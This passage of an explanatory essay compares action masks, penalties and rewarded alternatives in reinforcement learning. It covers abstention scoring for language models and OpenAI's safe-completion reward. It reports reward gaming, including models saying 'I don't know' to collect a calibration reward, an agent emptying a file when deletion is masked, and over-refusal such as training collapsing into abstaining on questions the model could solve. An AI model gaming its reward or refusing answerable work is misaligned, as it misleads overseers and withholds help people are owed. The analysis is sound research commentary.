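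The number of wrong squares helps explain the difference. The largest map has 576 squares, and about 574 of them are wrong. If the agent starts with equal probabilities and gets a penalty for one wrong square, the probability that square loses is spread over the other 575, and 573 of those are also wrong. A mask moves all the probability to the two right squares at once.

But a mask doesn't teach the agent to avoid what it forbids. Huang and Ontañón show that the update to a masked action's score is zero, so the score doesn't change. Suppose each restaurant has its own score, the designer masks A, and the agent learns to go to C 99% of the time and to B 1%. If the designer then removes the mask, the agent goes to A about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows a similar effect. On the largest map, agents whose mask had been removed gave about 150 orders per episode to squares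 without a valid unit, although they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

These results come from only four runs per condition, and they concern invalid orders, which achieve nothing, so the agent has no reason to look for a way round the mask. It does have a reason when the forbidden action would have earned a high reward. For example, if the designer masks an agent's command for deleting files but leaves the command for overwriting them, the agent can empty a file instead. To prevent this, the designer would have to mask every command with the same effect, which requires the same list of harms that a penalty on specific actions needs.

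### When every action breaks the rule

Suppose the agent must not queue, and all three restaurants have queues. The food is still worth 12, 11 and 10, and queuing subtracts 4 at A, 8 at B and 1 at C.

If a mask covers all three restaurants, they all get the same huge negative score, and the softmax formula gives each a probability of one third, whatever the agent has learned. So the agent goes to B, where the queue is longest, more often than an agent that had learned to prefer C would. The mask also gives the agent no reason to avoid this situation. A penalty at the restaurants would lower the return of walking down that street, but with a mask, lunch there is still worth 11 on average.

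Penalising the queues preserves the difference between a short queue and a long one. When λ is above 2/3, C is the best choice, because 10 − λ is greater than both 12 − 4λ and 11 − 8λ. But if the budget is zero, even C breaks the rule, so λ never stops rising. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, so it gives no guarantee here, and neither does Overman and Bayati's.

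In practice, if the penalty's weight λ rises without limit, the agent ends up choosing the smallest violation, however much reward it gives up. Suppose a fourth restaurant, D, has no food and a queue that counts as 0.99. C is clearly better for lunch, but once λ passes 1,000 the agent goes to D, because the 0.01 reduction in queuing, multiplied by λ, now outweighs C's food. The designer can prevent this by capping λ at, say, 10. The agent then stays at C, but the rule has become an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight.

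Choosing the smallest violation is harder when there are several rules. If one restaurant exceeds the limit on waiting and another exceeds the limit on cost, the designer has to decide how many extra minutes are as bad as an extra dollar. That means setting penalty weights again, even though each rule was supposed to hold no matter what breaking it would gain.

The designer can instead leave one action that no rule ever forbids. If "skip lunch" is never masked, it gets all the probability when the program masks the three restaurants, even if the agent has never chosen it before. Similarly, a program could mask "send" whenever two contacts match a name, leaving only "ask the user". The agent would then ask which Anna the user meant without having learned to, though the program would have to detect the ambiguity. The mask then determines what the agent does as well as what it doesn't do, but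 only because the designer has chosen the substitute. This approach also requires an action that is acceptable in every situation, which an agent driving a car may not have.

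## Does it work better to reward a chosen alternative?

A designer who knows which substitute they want can reward it instead of masking everything else. In the lunch example, a penalty of 4 on A sent the agent to B, but a reward of 4 for C sent it to C. Developers have tried this with language models, rewarding them for answering "I don't know" instead of making something up, and for offering safer help when a request is dangerous.

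### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make up answers partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

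Suppose a test instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the designer sets L = t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 here, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

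Adding 3 to every score gives 4 for a correct answer, 3 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. No score is negative any more, but adding a constant doesn't change the preferences in a single choice. The threshold for answering depends only on the gaps between the scores, and the gap between abstaining and being wrong is still three times the gap between being correct and abstaining.

Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which is the usual scoring plus a credit of 0.75 for abstaining. So a reward for one chosen alternative can replace the penalty here, although it couldn't with three restaurants. This works because the model can choose only whether to answer or abstain, not whether to be correct, so answering has just one alternative. The size of the scores can still matter in training. At 80% confidence, answering is now better by only 0.05. If the designer also penalizes the model for departing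 from a reference policy, dividing the scores by 4 has the same effect as making that penalty four times as large.

The designer still has to choose t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They suggest stating in the question how answers will be scored, so that the model can adjust. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions without further training. When the prompt stated scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were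 too confident to abstain enough.

### Training with three scores

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such scores as rewards to train models with GRPO. The models got 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. For comparison, other versions got −1 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, or −0.5 or 0.5. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which answered factual questions with the help of search results.

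| Reward for abstaining | Threshold this implies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When abstaining was penalized as much as an error, the model almost never abstained. When the reward for abstaining was 0, its rate of wrong answers fell by 20.1 percentage points and its rate of correct answers fell by 3.7. About 16% of the answers it gave up would therefore have been correct, well below the 50% threshold, so most of this abstention was what the designers wanted.

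Wei and colleagues describe the abstention in the last row as excessive. Compared with the row above, the model lost 6.1 points of correct answers to avoid 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers it gave up were correct. But a reward of 0.5 makes abstaining better whenever the model is less than 75% sure, so the model was responding correctly to its reward. Wei and colleagues' main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives nothing for abstaining, and on it the model trained with a reward of 0 scores higher, by 37.2 to 34.7. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, by about 51.6 to 49.2. Whether abstention is excessive depends partly on how much a correct answer is worth compared with the harm of a wrong one.

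Training a model to abstain can make it abstain on questions it could already answer. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model by imitation to say "I don't know" when it can't answer a question. After training on factual questions, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83%. Abstention doesn't explain the whole drop, because ordinary imitation training without it also cut the success rate, to 16.3%. The model trained with three scores abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

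Rewarding abstention only where the model lacked knowledge lowered scores when Wei and colleagues tried it. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question. If none was correct, they gave 1 for abstaining on that question and −1 for anything else. Averaged over four tests, the score for correct minus wrong answers fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. If so, an alternative chosen for reward before training may no longer be the right one by the end.

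*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with other models. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

### When the model stops answering

A model that compared the two options for each question would follow these scores exactly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training might not produce such a model. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Answering is worth 0.6 on the easy questions and −1.8 on the hard ones, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones, which averages 0.3, while answering everything averages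 −0.6. If the model first learns to answer less in general, it may stop answering the easy questions too.

The average reward rises from −0.6 to 0 as the model learns to refuse everything, which looks like progress to the designer. By then the model seldom answers even easy questions, so it seldom gets the reward that would teach it to answer again. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model doesn't help much. If the original model answered 88% of questions, the penalty for never answering is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before it is multiplied by its weight β. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, while the model gains about 0.5 by refusing everything. The penalty's effect on training also weakens as answers become rare, at the same rate as the reward's effect.

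GRPO can make this worse by changing the penalty. Its standard version subtracts the average reward for a question, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions with a reward of 0, and the other is a wrong answer with a reward of −3. After the division, the wrong answer counts as −2.65. It would also count as −2.65 if its reward were −1 or −9, and a lone correct answer would count as +2.65. So when answers are rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5 whatever the designer chose.

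Che and colleagues report that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. This collapse happens only under certain conditions, including that answering everything loses points on average and that the model's decisions on different questions depend on a shared, limited signal. Their mathematical results don't fully cover an ordinary language model. One of Wei and colleagues' models, a Qwen model without search results, gave more wrong answers than correct ones before training, so the first condition held, but after training it still answered about a third of the questions from the main test.

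Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar condition when they rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" to school maths problems. The model did not end up refusing nearly everything in any run where attempting an answer initially earned more reward on average than abstaining.

They also found that rewarding the desired response too generously can spread it to cases where it is wrong. They asked two models whether computer programs were correct. The models earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", whether or not it was true, and a larger one for answering "buggy" if they also supplied an input on which the program failed. When a "buggy" answer on a faulty program was worth twice as much on average as "correct", the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was worth three times as much, one model recognised only 45% of correct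 programs and the other 52%. Answering "buggy" never earned a reward on a correct program, since no input could make the program fail, but training on faulty programs had made the models more likely to give that answer on correct ones too.

### Changing the reward during training

Some designers adjust the reward for abstaining as the model changes. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, this reward starts lower for questions the model can usually answer. A correction then lowers the reward when the model abstains too often and raises it when the model does so too rarely. The correction works like a penalty weight that rises and falls with the number of violations, but it adjusts a reward instead.

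*TIAR* (2026) objects that scores of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 0.5 for every question. Its own reward for abstaining falls from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. But at a success rate of 0.5, abstaining and answering are still both worth 0, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The method doubles the difference between the two options when all attempts fail or all succeed. This may speed up learning, but a designer who wants the model to answer only above 75% confidence still has to change the spacing between the scores.

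In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model gets a fixed reward for abstaining, which it can do at any point while writing an answer. Abstaining ends the response, so the model can collect the reward only once per answer, unlike an agent that is rewarded each time it returns to a temptation and refrains.

### Abstaining in form only

A model can also say "I don't know" because the words earn a reward, whether or not it knows. This can happen when a designer rewards accurate confidence. Suppose a model gives an answer and reports a confidence c, and receives

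1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For any given answer, the best report is the true probability that it is correct. But a model that is 60% sure expects only 0.76 from giving its best answer and reporting 0.6. If it says "I don't know" and reports a confidence of 0, the grader marks the answer wrong, the report is perfectly accurate, and the model gets 1.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small Qwen and Gemma models abstained in this way. Part of its evidence is that abstention rose as accuracy fell, but this would also happen if a model abstained honestly. The comparison between reward schemes is more convincing, because abstention was generally less common under rewards that gave the models no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

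An extra point for being correct removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. When the model is 60% sure, its best answer then has an expected score of 0.76 + 0.6 = 1.36, compared with 1 for a deliberate error. In general, a best answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of 1 + p², which is never less than 1.

Che and colleagues recommend this combination to fix the collapse too. During training, the model always answers and reports its confidence. When people use the model, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. Because the model never chooses between answering and abstaining in training, it can't learn to abstain too often. The designer can also change the threshold later without retraining. They report that this improved accuracy and calibration in their experiments, and that the models answered more questions. They therefore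 address the overuse of a rewarded alternative by no longer rewarding it and having a program choose it, much as a mask does.

### Safer help with dangerous requests

Abstaining is at least easy to recognise, but the best response to a dangerous request varies from case to case. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an example of how this could go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a model trained this way, how to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the question as a technical problem, but refused when a slightly different wording sounded more suspicious.

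Their new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user. One reward model scores its safety from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative. The total reward is

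helpfulness × safety

Asked about the firework compound, GPT-5 declined to give any figures but offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

The table gives some invented scores for a request like this one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with the most dangerous details left out | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General safety advice and a referral | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
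| Refusal without explanation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If training only penalized unsafe content, a model could avoid every penalty by refusing everything. Here an unexplained refusal earns nothing, so the model has a reason to find something useful to say. But full instructions also earn nothing, so the model has no reason to prefer an unexplained refusal to them. Yuan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting a well-explained refusal as helpful. Another weakness, shown in the two middle rows, is that a slightly unsafe response can earn more than a safe one if it is helpful enough, so the designer still has to decide how much safety to give up for a gain in helpfulness.

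### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model judged whether each response was safe and, if it was, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, the new training made responses safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. On openly malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point. The new version did slightly worse in one category, giving unsafe responses more often to malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less serious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and by 10 on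 malicious ones.

The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts shows that the model learned to offer alternatives, but not that the people who asked had any use for them. The grader gave an unexplained refusal 1 point, a refusal with some safety education 2, and a response with concrete alternatives 3. Since the new training rewarded explanations and alternatives, the model was bound to score higher if the training worked at all.

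OpenAI also had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them its safety policy or telling them which model wrote each response. In the controlled pair, these reviewers judged 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%. This is better evidence because the reviewers used their own standards, but the test wasn't independent, since OpenAI developed the method, chose the prompts and ran the evaluation.

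*ALTSTEER* (2026), a later and more cautious method, adjusts a model's internal activity while it is responding. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, and tries only to add explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This rules out the partial answers that OpenAI's method allows, but it also prevents the model from using a good alternative to justify answering more of the original request.

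Either way, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a good alternative. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to permit general information but forbid detailed practical help. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires a polite refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. An alternative that sounds safe can also be useless or harmful. Someone who has just swallowed poison needs specific instructions, and general safety advice may waste time. Doing nothing is similarly dangerous for an agent that is driving a car. OpenAI's reward models base their scores only on the request and the final response, not on what happens to the user afterwards, so a model could earn a high reward for a checklist that only looks useful.
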